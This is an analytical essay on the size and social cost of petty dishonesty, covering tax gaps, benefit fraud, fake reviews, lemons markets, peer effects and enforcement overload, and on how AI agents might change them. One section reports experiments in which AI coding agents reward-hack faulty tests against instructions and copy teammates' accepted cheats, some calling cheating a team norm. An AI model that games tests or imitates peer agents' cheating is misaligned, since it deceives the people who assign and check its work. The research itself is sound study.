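The tax gap is the tax legally owed minus the tax paid voluntarily and on time. The IRS (2024), the US tax authority, projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, so taxpayers paid about 85% of their tax on time. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, late payments and enforcement will eventually recover about $90 billion of the gap. That leaves a net gap of $606 billion.

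Much of this figure doesn't involve lying. Taxpayers correctly reported $94 billion of it but didn't pay on time. Another $63 billion is tax owed by people who filed late or not at all. Some of them were trying to avoid detection, but they made no false statement. The remaining $539 billion is underreporting, which is tax understated on returns filed on time. This includes petty dishonesty, honest mistakes, and large-scale evasion.

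The IRS estimates individual underreporting from random audits, most recently of returns for 2014 to 2016. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that auditors found $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax, and that correcting for what they missed raised the estimate to $278 billion. For sole proprietors, who like the decorator run an unincorporated business alone, the correction raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

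The IRS adjusts each examiner's results to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, after allowing for other differences between the returns. Nearly half of the individual estimate is therefore money that no auditor found. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the corrected figure was too high or too low. It misses any cheating that no examiner can detect, but if examiners wrongly identify tax as unpaid, the correction can spread their mistakes to other returns. The IRS publishes no margin of error for the tax gap. It has also cut its random sample to about 4,000 returns a year, which makes examiners harder to compare. The method generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income.

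The IRS was due to update its tax gap estimate in autumn 2025. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and told senators that the agency was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". By 17 November 2026 the update had not appeared and had no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

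Even an on-time update might have revealed little about AI, because the recent figures are projections that generally apply compliance rates from 2014–2016 to a larger tax base. The gap grew by $200 billion between then and 2022 mainly because taxpayers owed more. The US figures are therefore a baseline from before people could delegate a tax return to a language model, and they would not show whether AI has since made Americans much less honest with the IRS.

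### How much is deliberate, and how much is petty

The IRS doesn't have the data to separate deliberate cheating from honest mistakes, but its random audits offer some evidence. In 2014 and 2015, about 21.5 million taxpayers reported income as sole proprietors. Auditors found that 65% of them had reported too little, by about $13,500 on average, while 7.5% had reported too much, by about $3,500. If honest mistakes favoured the government half the time, they would account for only about 7.5 of those 65 percentage points. They probably favour the taxpayer more often than that, because a person who misunderstands the rules may deduct a private phone bill in good faith, and few people make the opposite mistake. Still, an imbalance this large is hard to explain without a good deal of deliberate cheating.

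Most of the sums involved are amounts an ordinary person could owe. The $34 billion in additional income tax that auditors found averages roughly $2,400 for each of the 14 million or so people who underreported. With the correction, the average is about $5,700, assuming the same people owe the extra money. However, a small number of large cheats could be responsible for much of the total.

In September 2026, GAO published its first estimate of tax fraud alone. *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss at $116–304 billion, about 2–6% of all federal tax owed. GAO simulated losses from three sources: the IRS's own cases of fraud and potential fraud, potential fraud within the tax gap, and tax evaded in the shadow economy, where people hide legal work from the government. Petty dishonesty makes up an unknown share of the total, which includes a decorator's undeclared cash job as well as refunds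 that organised criminals collect by filing returns in stolen names.

*GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill* (GovIntegrity, 2026) adds this range to GAO's 2024 estimate that fraud costs federal spending programmes $233–521 billion a year. It arrives at $349–825 billion, but warns that the two studies cover different years and use different data and models. The spending estimate also reflects the pandemic, when relief money was unusually easy to obtain by fraud. The sum is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary people take in a normal year.

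### British benefits

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has better data on intent. Each year its specialists check a sample of benefit claims and classify the reason for any incorrect payment. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), it overpaid £9.9 billion in the 2025–26 financial year, or 3.2% of its spending on benefits. Fraud accounted for 2.2% of spending (about £6.8 billion), claimants' honest mistakes for 0.6%, and officials' mistakes for 0.4%.

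The division depends partly on judgment, because DWP counts an overpayment as fraud even if its reviewers only suspect that the claimant meant to deceive. The reviewers also judge what claimants could be expected to know. People who receive Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, are supposed to report improvements in their condition. DWP left £1.03 billion of overpayments on this benefit out of its headline figures because it didn't think the claimants could reasonably have known to report the change. That is more than the £660 million it did count for the same benefit.

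Most of the fraud looks petty in kind. Universal Credit, which goes to people who are out of work or on low pay, accounts for £5.4 billion of it. More than 60% of that comes from people who fail to declare earnings, savings or a live-in partner. But small overpayments aren't necessarily dishonest. More than half of the overpaid claims for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, were wrong by less than £10 a week, and on that benefit honest mistakes by claimants cost more than fraud.

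Keeping quiet about a partner or a savings account takes as little effort as leaving a cash job off a tax return, so a large part of present losses comes from cheating that effort never deterred. AI agents could still increase this cheating by making people feel less guilty, or add other kinds of false claims that do take work.

DWP's figures are also recent enough to reflect some early effect of AI. The latest sample covers claims from September 2024 to October 2025, when chatbots were already in wide use. The overall overpayment rate did not change significantly from the year before, and fraud in Universal Credit has fallen back to its pre-pandemic level. Fraud in Personal Independence Payment rose from 0.4% to 1.4% of spending, mostly because more claimants failed to report that their condition had improved. That is again an omission, and there is no particular reason to blame AI. So there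 was no general surge by late 2025, though today's more capable agents arrived after most of these claims.

### British taxes

*Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), from the UK tax authority HMRC, estimates that British taxpayers failed to pay £59.2 billion in 2024-25. It attributes 35% of this to carelessness, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, puts evasion, the hidden economy and criminal attacks on the tax system together at 26%, or about £15 billion. Criminal attacks made up 9% of the gap in the previous year's estimates. If that share has held, evasion and the hidden economy account for about £10 billion, some of it owed by people who gained large sums.

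These shares are rough. HMRC calls the breakdown by behaviour illustrative and says it relies partly on expert judgement (*7. Tax gaps*, 2025). Its estimates of the total gap also change substantially. It first put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8% of tax due, then at 5.7%, and now at 6.6%. Taxpayers' behaviour that year was already fixed, so the revisions come entirely from better data and new methods.

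One problem is that the samples are small. Corporation tax makes up about half of the small-business tax gap, and TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) points out that HMRC bases this part on random audits of just 337 returns, out of about 5.1 million small businesses. The resulting estimate ranges from £9 billion to £23 billion. Random audits also work better for some kinds of cheating than others. TaxWatch's *The gap in the Tax Gap* explains that a tax office can correct the errors in a sample of returns and scale them up, but can't do this for money in an anonymous offshore account it doesn't know about.

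HMRC adjusts its random audit results for undetected cheating using multipliers that the IRS developed. If those multipliers are wrong, the British estimates contain the same error, so agreement between the two countries' estimates would be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why totals for shops, insurers and reviews are weaker

Many of the widely quoted totals for false refunds, padded insurance claims and fake reviews come from trade associations and companies that sell fraud detection. Those companies benefit from high estimates. Their figures may still be accurate, but the incentive is a reason to want the underlying data, which outsiders often can't see.

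Suppose a vendor asks 200 retail managers what share of returned goods is fraudulent, then multiplies the average answer by the value of all returns in the country. The managers can count the false claims they catch, but can only guess how many they miss. Those with a serious fraud problem are probably also more willing to answer. Small differences in the average change the estimate by billions of dollars. If returns total $500 billion, an average of 12% instead of 8% adds $20 billion.

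Definitions cause as much trouble as sampling. A total for refund fraud may include organised gangs, stolen goods and theft by staff, as well as customers who wear a dress once and return it as the shop's rules allow. Insurers have to decide whether to count only lies they can prove or every claim they suspect or reduce. If a customer says her stolen bicycle was worth £500 and the insurer pays £350, she may have lied, or they may disagree about what an old bicycle is worth.

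The cost of fake reviews is even harder to estimate, because nobody sees the loss. In another invented calculation, an analyst finds that 5% of reviews are fake and that reviews influence $100 billion of purchases, and concludes that fake reviews cost shoppers $5 billion. This treats every dollar spent under the influence of a fake review as wasted. If only one in ten of those purchases would have been different without the fake review, and a shopper who buys the wrong thing loses a fifth of its price, the cost is $100 million. To know which estimate is closer, the analyst would need to measure what share of purchases fake reviews change and how much shoppers lose on those purchases.

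Such totals can still be useful for small questions. A shop that uses the same definition every year may learn something from a rise in suspicious refunds. But the totals are a bad basis for comparing fake reviews with benefit fraud, or for claiming that AI has increased cheating by some percentage across an industry.

### What two percentage points of tax would cost

If $696 billion is 15% of the tax owed, the total is about $4.6 trillion, and each percentage point is worth about $46 billion a year. In the tax game that Köbis and colleagues ran, participants intended machines to declare about two percentage points less of their income than human agents. That result alone doesn't justify predicting that AI agents will cost the US Treasury two percentage points of the tax owed, or about $93 billion a year.

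It is a coincidence that participants meant to declare 83–85% of their income and Americans pay 85% of their tax on time. The American figure includes companies, people who file honestly but pay late, and a great deal of tax that employers withhold from wages, whereas participants in the game could hide all their income.

A fairer extrapolation would use only income that taxpayers could easily hide. In 2014–2016, income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $126 billion of the annual tax gap, and people misreported about 55% of it. If the misreported part would have been taxed at the same rate as the rest, the full tax on this income was about $230 billion. Two percentage points of that is less than $5 billion. If that amount grew in line with the tax gap, it would have been a little over $6 billion in 2022, about a fifteenth of the first estimate.

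Even the $6 billion figure assumes that every one of these taxpayers moves from a human agent to a machine, when many now fill in their own returns, so it is not a forecast. Unlike in real tax filing, nobody in the game faced an audit or a fine, and the tax went to a charity. These differences could make the true effect larger or smaller.

The $6 billion estimate could also be too low. The two points measure what participants wanted, and the machines carried out requests for full cheating more than twice as often as people did. A real agent could also invent deductions or claim credits, which would put more of the tax base at risk than hiding income alone. The laboratory result is a reason to look for an effect, but the dollar figure depends mostly on assumptions the experiment did not test.

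A two-point fall in compliance might go unnoticed for years. Revisions alone have moved HMRC's estimate for a single past year by 1.8 points, and the American projections generally assume that compliance stays constant. DWP's annual reviews are the most likely of the three to reveal a change soon, at least in the benefits DWP samples that year.

### Transfers and net losses

The official totals count transfers, which leave the country as a whole no poorer. The $539 billion in US underreporting, the £59.2 billion British tax gap and DWP's £9.9 billion consist entirely of transfers, whether the cause was a lie or a mistake. The fraud losses that GAO estimates are also transfers, because somebody received the money. If an organised gang takes a refund abroad, the country does lose the money, though the world as a whole does not.

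In these statistics, "net" means after recoveries. DWP's net loss of £8.6 billion is what it overpaid minus what it got back, and the net tax gap leaves out tax that the IRS eventually collects. Neither is a net loss in the economist's sense, where society as a whole ends up with less.

Transfers can still be unfair, because honest taxpayers have to make up the difference or accept worse services. But the net loss comes from things the totals leave out, such as the time people spend cheating and officials spend catching them. The British government has given HMRC £1.7 billion over four years to pay for 5,500 extra compliance staff and 2,400 extra debt staff. That is about £425 million a year, less than 1% of the tax gap, and only part of it is a cost of dishonesty, since these employees also deal with mistakes and late payers. Honest people also spend time keeping records that nobody would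 need if everyone could be trusted. And customers may pass over a better decorator for one who is cheaper only because he evades tax.

Replacing the lost money by raising tax rates also has a cost, because some people then work or invest less. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra dollar of tax costs the economy 25 cents in this way. Replacing $93 billion would then cause a net loss of about $23 billion, and replacing $6 billion would cause a net loss of $1.5 billion.

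The private totals mix transfers and net losses more thoroughly. If a customer lies to get a refund on a working lamp and the shop throws the returned lamp away, the refund is a transfer but the lamp is a net loss. For a fake review, the money that changes hands is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose two kettles both sell for $30 and cost the same to make. A buyer would get $40 worth of use from one and $20 from the other, and a fake review persuades her to buy the worse one. The dishonest seller gains roughly what his rival loses, but the buyer misses out on $20 worth of use that nobody else gains.

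## When many small harms amount to more than their sum

If 100 shoppers each get $40 back for an undamaged lamp, the shop loses $4,000, and twice as many false claims cost it twice as much. The official totals for tax and benefits are added up the same way. But petty dishonesty does three kinds of damage that those totals leave out. Institutions take precautions against it that burden honest people. People can no longer rely on reviews and other signals to judge what is good. And people who see others cheat become more willing to cheat themselves.

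If AI agents raise the number of false claims from 230 to 370, as in the example with evenly spread moral costs, simple addition puts the shop's loss at $14,800, up from $9,200. The harm can grow much faster than the cheating only through precautions, lost information or weaker norms.

### Precautions that honest people pay for

Suppose the same shop receives 5,000 honest claims a year and has always taken its customers at their word. When false claims reach 370, it starts asking everyone who makes a claim to post the broken item back, which costs them $6 in time and postage per claim. Even if the rule stops every false claim, honest customers spend $30,000 a year to prevent $14,800 of false refunds. Those refunds only transferred money from the shop to dishonest customers, whereas the time and postage are a net loss. The shop may adopt the rule anyway, because it keeps the savings and its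 customers bear the cost.

This kind of harm increases in jumps. The cheat who finally persuades the shop to introduce a rule for everyone adds $30,000 in costs, but once the rule is in place, the 371st cheat adds nothing to that cost. The cost can also continue after the cheating stops, because a shop that no longer sees false claims can't easily tell whether its rule is preventing them or people have stopped trying.

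Estimates of fraud losses leave out the burdens that arise when people can't tell whom to trust. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described housewives in Indian bazaars picking stones out of rice, where someone had mixed in stones of the same colour and shape. A buyer who can't tell which merchant is honest has to check everyone's rice. Akerlof didn't estimate the size of this burden. An article in Slate describes similar burdens in richer countries, where employees spend years on qualifications that do little except prove they are clever and hard-working, and lenders avoid bad risks by refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

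### How bad sellers drive out good ones

Akerlof's main argument was about lost information. In his model, the owners of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone knew the quality of every car, and buyers had enough money, all the cars would be sold and both sides would gain. Because buyers can't tell the cars apart, all the cars have to sell at the same price.

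1. At $2,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and so $1,500 to a buyer. Nobody will pay $2,000 for it.
2. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars keep them. The cars still on offer are worth $750 on average to their owners and $1,125 to buyers, so $1,500 is too much as well.
3. At $1,125, the next-best cars disappear, and the average value to a buyer falls to about $844.

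The same thing happens at any price p. The cars on offer are worth between zero and p to their owners, or p/2 on average, which makes them worth 3p/4 on average to a buyer. That is always less than p, so no cars sell. The average car would have gained $500 in value by being sold, and that gain is lost.

The owner of a good car can't convince buyers by saying that it is good, because a dishonest owner of a bad car would say the same. Akerlof concluded that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market", and that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes the lost business as well as the money taken from buyers. In the extreme case, nobody buys a car, so nobody is cheated, and an estimate based only on dishonest sellers' takings would be zero despite the lost business.

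In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) built a version of the model in which people care about what they say. They found that having some sellers who dislike lying doesn't by itself make trade more likely. For that, the model also needs a traceability condition that prevents arbitrage, presumably because a dishonest trader could otherwise buy an honestly described bad car and resell it as a good one.

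The market in Akerlof's example collapses completely because of the numbers he chose. If each car were worth more than twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, all the cars would sell even though buyers couldn't judge their quality. Real markets also have dealers, and Akerlof noted that merchants can profit by judging quality and guaranteeing it. Some buyers also know the seller, as the Slate writer did when he bought his Volvo from his brother-in-law.

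A milder version of the argument fits fake reviews. Suppose a good kettle costs $32 to make and gives its buyer $40 worth of use, while a bad one costs $15 and gives $20. Half of all kettles are good, honest reviewers praise only those, and buyers will pay whatever they expect a praised kettle to be worth. If a tenth of the bad kettles get fake praise, the average praised kettle is worth about $38. If half of them do, it is worth about $33. In both cases, the makers of good kettles earn less but stay in business. Once the share passes two-thirds, the average falls below $32 and they can no longer cover their costs. The damage from an extra batch of fake reviews therefore depends on how many there already are, and can be small or large. Only measurement could show how close real shopping sites are to such a threshold.

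### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best measurement of a signal losing its value comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. It compares coding jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones, using data on about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

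The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one addressed the job. To stop recycled text from scoring well, they removed the points for tailoring from any proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They also recorded how long each freelancer took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, freelancers took about a minute and a half on average, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

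Employers gave less weight to good proposals after ChatGPT was released. Before then, a proposal scoring one standard deviation above average improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By spring 2024 this had fallen to $14.85. The score no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer to write scored lower. Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

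Freelancers' tailored proposals used to help clients identify capable workers, because writing one took effort and capable workers found that effort more worthwhile. Once anyone could produce one in seconds with AI, proposals no longer separated capable workers from the rest. This can happen without any lying, since a freelancer who has an AI write her proposal may be able to do the job and needn't claim anything false. Honesty alone therefore can't make proposals informative again. The same worry applies to degrees, which rest partly on written work.

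To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, far from the empty market Akerlof described. Employers got worse workers at lower prices, and freelancers no longer had to spend time writing. The simulation is more extreme than what had happened by 2024, when employers still gave proposals some weight, and it covers small jobs where competition keeps prices low. It suggests that losing a signal can be very unfair to the people who relied on it without making the market as a whole much poorer.

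### When people cheat because others do

Many people obey a rule only as long as others do, which economists studying shared projects call conditional cooperation. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested this in *Why people follow rules*, using a rule that had no purpose. Online participants moved a circle across a screen towards a finishing line, losing money every second, and the instructions told them to wait at a red light on the way. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Even so, 55% to 70% of people waited in the basic versions of the experiment, which cost them about half their earnings.

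The researchers then showed participants how other people had behaved. Among those who saw nobody else, 77% waited. Seeing one rule-breaker in a group lowered that share by about eight percentage points, and when all six of the others jumped the light, only 55% waited. Seeing others obey made no clear difference. Some of the effect of seeing rule-breakers remained when participants later did the task alone again.

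More than half of the participants still waited when everyone they saw had broken the rule. In a separate experiment, 159 people said whether they would follow the rule depending on how many others did. About 20% would always follow it, 34% would never follow it, and 31% would follow it if enough others did. The remaining 15% showed no consistent pattern. Cheating can therefore spread to many people, but it stops well short of everyone.

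It is less certain that lying spreads this way. When Abeler and colleagues changed participants' beliefs about how often others reported a high-paying draw, the participants' own reports didn't detectably change. Seeing someone break a rule may influence people more than hearing a statistic, or people may treat honesty as a more private matter than waiting at a pointless traffic light.

Evidence from real cheating points to a larger effect. *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, by Carrell, Malmstrom and West, estimated that each additional cheat led another 0.61 to 0.75 students to cheat. It used self-reports from people who had attended the three main US military academies, in the classes of 1959 to 2002. If the figure is two-thirds, the first cheat leads to two-thirds of another, then four-ninths, and so on, for a total of three including the first. In the shop, that multiplier would turn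 the 140 extra cheats that agents create into 420.

That estimate may be too high, because students who share teachers and badly supervised exams may all cheat more without influencing one another. Carrell and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at students who had cheated in high school, before they met their college classmates. Each of those students led an average of 0.33 to 0.47 others to cheat in college. Even the larger estimates are below one, so each round of imitation is smaller than the last and the spread eventually stops.

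Honesty can spread too. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2020) analyses an Austrian field experiment in which the authorities wrote to households suspected of not paying their television licence fee. Neighbours who had received no letter also became more likely to start paying. According to *Contagious compliance*, the Hertie School's summary of the research, the data covered more than 500,000 households and this indirect effect was nearly as large in total as the direct one. The neighbours may have heard about the letters and feared getting one themselves, in which case deterrence spread without any change in norms.

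All these people could see or hear what others were doing. When a shopper's agent files a false refund claim, other shoppers don't see it, which should slow imitation. The practice could still spread if people boast about their refunds online, or if an agent tells a shopper that most customers ask for a little more than they lost.

### AI agents that copy one another

Agents can also pick up cheating directly from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agent sessions. The agents faced the same kind of faulty programming test used in the experiments on unprompted cheating, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In the main experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or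 rejected each submission.

Working alone, 7% of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

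Vaid interprets the "accepted" label as a form of permission. But a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. Correcting the label removes the permission, but agents can still see the method, so the two explanations call for different remedies.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheat was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, it did carry over when agents kept the same conversation open. Memory and the choice of model both seem to matter. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts.

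*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* found a much smaller average effect. In its 420 teams, 62.9% of agents cheated when the scripted teammate stayed silent, 66.2% when it admitted to cheating, and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem honestly. The agents in a team had different tasks, so they couldn't copy a solution. The message hardly affected the models that always or never cheated, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a dishonest one, and 45% with an honest one.

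Some agents adopted the dishonest teammate's excuse as well as its behaviour. The teammate's message claimed that everyone cheats on broken tests. Among the agents that cheated after this message, 13.7% described cheating as normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated alongside a silent teammate. Several called it the team's norm, although their only evidence was that one message.

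In both sets of experiments, agents cheated on tasks that someone had assigned to them, against that person's instructions. None lied to the public on a user's behalf. An agent that files one person's expense claim also doesn't normally see what other people's agents have filed. The results would apply more closely to a company whose agents share a memory of past claims, where one padded claim that the accounts department paid could serve as a model for later ones.

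### Whether a harm too small to notice is wrong

Someone who adds one false review to thousands can more plausibly say that it makes no difference than someone who takes $40 from a shop, since the shop is clearly $40 worse off. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is a good excuse.

Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony. Parfit argued, in a passage quoted in the New Statesman, that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". On this view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that this settles the matter, and asks whether a torturer who causes one victim excruciating pain really does nothing worse than one who gives a thousand victims an undetectable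 amount each.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, wanted to judge each person's act only by what it brings about, so he considered its chance of making a large difference. Suppose a supermarket orders more chickens only after every 100th sale, and then orders 100. A customer who doesn't know how close the count is has a one in 100 chance of causing that order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. Kagan rejected dividing the total harm by the number of people involved, because belonging to a harmful group doesn't show that one's own act changed anything.

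The same reasoning applies to false reviews. Suppose a bad kettle has 2,000 reviews averaging 4.2 stars and the site displays one decimal place. It would take about 286 false five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.3, so each has roughly a one in 286 chance of changing the displayed rating. If the higher rating leads 100 more people to buy the wrong kettle and each loses $20 worth of use, the harm is $2,000. So although one false review most likely changes nothing, its expected harm is about $7.

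Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, showed that this calculation can fail when people know more about the thresholds. He imagined a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of triggering a larger print run, so the expected effect is far less than one T-shirt. Similarly, a reviewer might know that the kettle's average is exactly 4.20 and that only a handful of other people are posting false reviews. It would take more than 130 false reviews to raise the displayed figure to 4.3, so his own would almost certainly not change it. Kagan's $7 doesn't apply to every false review, but it is a reasonable estimate for someone who doesn't know where the average stands or how many others are cheating.

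In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky, who calls this the Problem of Collective Harm, objected to a different step in his argument. The argument requires some point at which one more act makes things worse, and in some cases there may be no such point, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. A displayed rating has exact thresholds, but shoppers' general trust in reviews probably doesn't, and it is hard to estimate the chance that one false review would end that trust.

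Nefsky also imagined torturers who each clearly benefit from pressing the button, which is closer to the position of a man who gets a free dinner for his review. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that if the benefit outweighs the small harm, repeating the trade a thousand times is worthwhile too, and if it doesn't, each act is already wrong. The benefit of petty dishonesty is usually smaller than it looks. The dinner is worth $20 to the reviewer but costs the café owner something to provide, and any extra business the owner gains comes largely from other cafés. Even a small expected harm to diners could outweigh the remaining net benefit.

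The excuse that one more review changes nothing is weakest where reviews are few. If a café has six reviews averaging four stars, one false five-star review raises the average to 4.14, and anybody choosing where to eat can see the change. The reviewer has also told a lie, however many reviews there are. Budolfson points out that a person who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without him. Many people would say something similar about deceiving strangers for a free meal. Believing the excuse may still make the lie easier to tell, and this belief lowers the moral cost in the decision rule whether or not it is correct.

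## How a rise in cheating can overload enforcement

People who cheat can make one another safer, even without coordinating, because investigators have limited time. If false claims grow faster than the number of investigators, each cheat is less likely to be caught. The lower risk makes cheating more attractive, and the extra cheating lowers the risk further. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a study of crime control for the US Department of Justice, calls this overload "enforcement swamping" and compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in numbers. A surge of honest claims can have a similar effect.

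### Two people and one punishment

Mark Kleiman had worked on the idea since 1993, and in 2009 he and Beau Kilmer published a mathematical version. Kleiman explained its logic with a small game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In the game, Al and Bob, who have no scruples, must each either spend $10 to obey a rule or risk a $15 fine for breaking it. The enforcer can fine only one person per round, so if both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of being fined.

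Al moves first and Bob sees what he does. If Al obeys, Bob would face a certain fine of $15 for breaking the rule, so he pays the $10 to obey. If Al breaks the rule, Bob's expected fine is only $7.50, so he breaks it too. Al can predict Bob's response, so he knows that obeying would cost him $10, while breaking the rule would cost him $7.50 on average. Both therefore break the rule, and the enforcer fines one of them in every round.

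If the enforcer can issue two fines per round, each man knows that breaking the rule will cost him $15. Both obey, and the enforcer fines nobody. More capacity to punish can therefore reduce both cheating and punishment.

### A thousand people and fifty punishments

Suppose 1,000 people can each file one false claim a year. The enforcer can recognise false claims but has time to punish only 50 people a year. Each penalty is $100, and every cheat is equally likely to be punished. As before, people cheat when their net gain, after accounting for effort and moral reluctance, is larger than the expected penalty. For 40 committed cheats the net gain is $150, so they cheat even when punishment is certain. Another 460 people would have a net gain of $20 each, and the other 500 never cheat.

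The expected penalty is the full $100 when there are 50 or fewer cheats, and $5,000 divided by the number of cheats when there are more.

If only the 40 committed people cheat, the enforcer punishes them all. Anyone who joined them would lose $100 to gain $20, so nobody does. If 500 people cheat, each has a 10% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $10, so none of them has a reason to stop. Both situations are stable, with the same people, the same enforcer and the same penalty. The tipping point between them is 250 cheats, where the expected penalty equals the $20 gain. With 200 cheats, the expected penalty is $25, so people drop out until only 40 are left. With 300, it is about $17, so people join until there are 500.

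Now suppose AI agents reduce effort and moral costs, so that the 460 would gain $60 each instead of $20. The low state persists, because the enforcer still has time to punish all 40 cheats. But the tipping point falls to about 83 cheats, so a burst of 44 extra cheats is now enough to push the system into the high state, down from more than 210.

Suppose agents also turn 50 of the people who never cheated into committed cheats, which makes 90 in all. One more person who cheated would face an expected penalty of about $55, less than the $60 gain. The low-cheating state therefore no longer exists, and the other 460 start cheating too.

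| Situation | Cheats in the low state | Tipping point | Cheats in the high state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 250 | 500 |
| Net gain rises from $20 to $60 | 40 | about 83 | 500 |
| Committed cheats also rise to 90 | none exists | none exists | 550 |

Keeping the low state would have taken 55 punishments a year, only five more than the enforcer has. Even with 55, one person who cheated by misjudging the odds would tip the system out of that state. Once 550 people are cheating, the enforcer needs more than 330 punishments a year to raise the expected penalty above $60. It would need that many only until the 460 had stopped, after which 55 would again be enough.

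Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, similarly found that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market grows than afterwards. A company working for the tobacco firm Altria funded the study, which is a reason to be careful with its advice on cigarettes, but the arithmetic of acting early doesn't depend on the product.

Kleiman thought the low-violation state was fairly safe, because offenders would have to coordinate to overwhelm the enforcer and they rarely do. AI agents might make it less safe. No such case is on record, but if an update made a popular agent more willing to inflate claims, thousands of its users could start cheating in the same month without any of them planning it.

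### What happens when the assumptions change

There can be a tipping point even if the 460 people don't all have the same gain. If their gains ran evenly from $0 to $40, still averaging $20, the stable states would be 40 and about 320 cheats, with a tipping point near 180. Adding $40 to everyone's gain would lower the tipping point to about 64. But if the gains ran only from $0 to $30, there would be no stable state with many cheats, and any burst of cheating would die out. Whether a real system can tip therefore depends on how much people stand to gain from cheating, and AI agents may change that amount.

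A more serious objection is that people don't calculate like this. St. John, Dorward and colleagues (2025) review studies of deterrence in *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* and report that the certainty and severity of punishment at best weakly predict whether people obey the law. Ranger patrols in protected areas, for example, seem to deter illegal activity only slightly and briefly. People also obey many rules when the chance of punishment is almost zero, as the die-roll experiments found. Some of this evidence concerns people who hunt or gather to feed themselves, who may respond less to the risk of punishment than someone deciding whether to pad an expense claim.

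A weak response to risk makes overload less likely, but only while cheating isn't very profitable. Suppose only 115 of the 460 consider the risk, and the rest stay honest. Then at most 155 people ever cheat, which is below the original tipping point of 250, so the high state can't exist. Once agents raise the gain to $60, the tipping point falls to 83 and the high state becomes possible again.

People also take time to notice that the risk of being caught has changed. Kleiman gave the example of 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day, so if everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is $3. Four attendants would raise it to $12, making legal parking cheaper, but a driver who already gets a ticket every couple of weeks may not notice the change for some time. Ten attendants would ticket every car. A driver who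 had expected a 10% risk would then get tickets two days in a row, which would have only a 1% chance of happening at that risk, and would soon realise that the risk had risen.

Few taxpayers can learn their audit risk from experience, because most never face an audit. If they overestimate the risk, that helps the tax office deter cheating. News of staff cuts could remove this advantage, as could an AI agent that looked up the real audit rate for a taxpayer.

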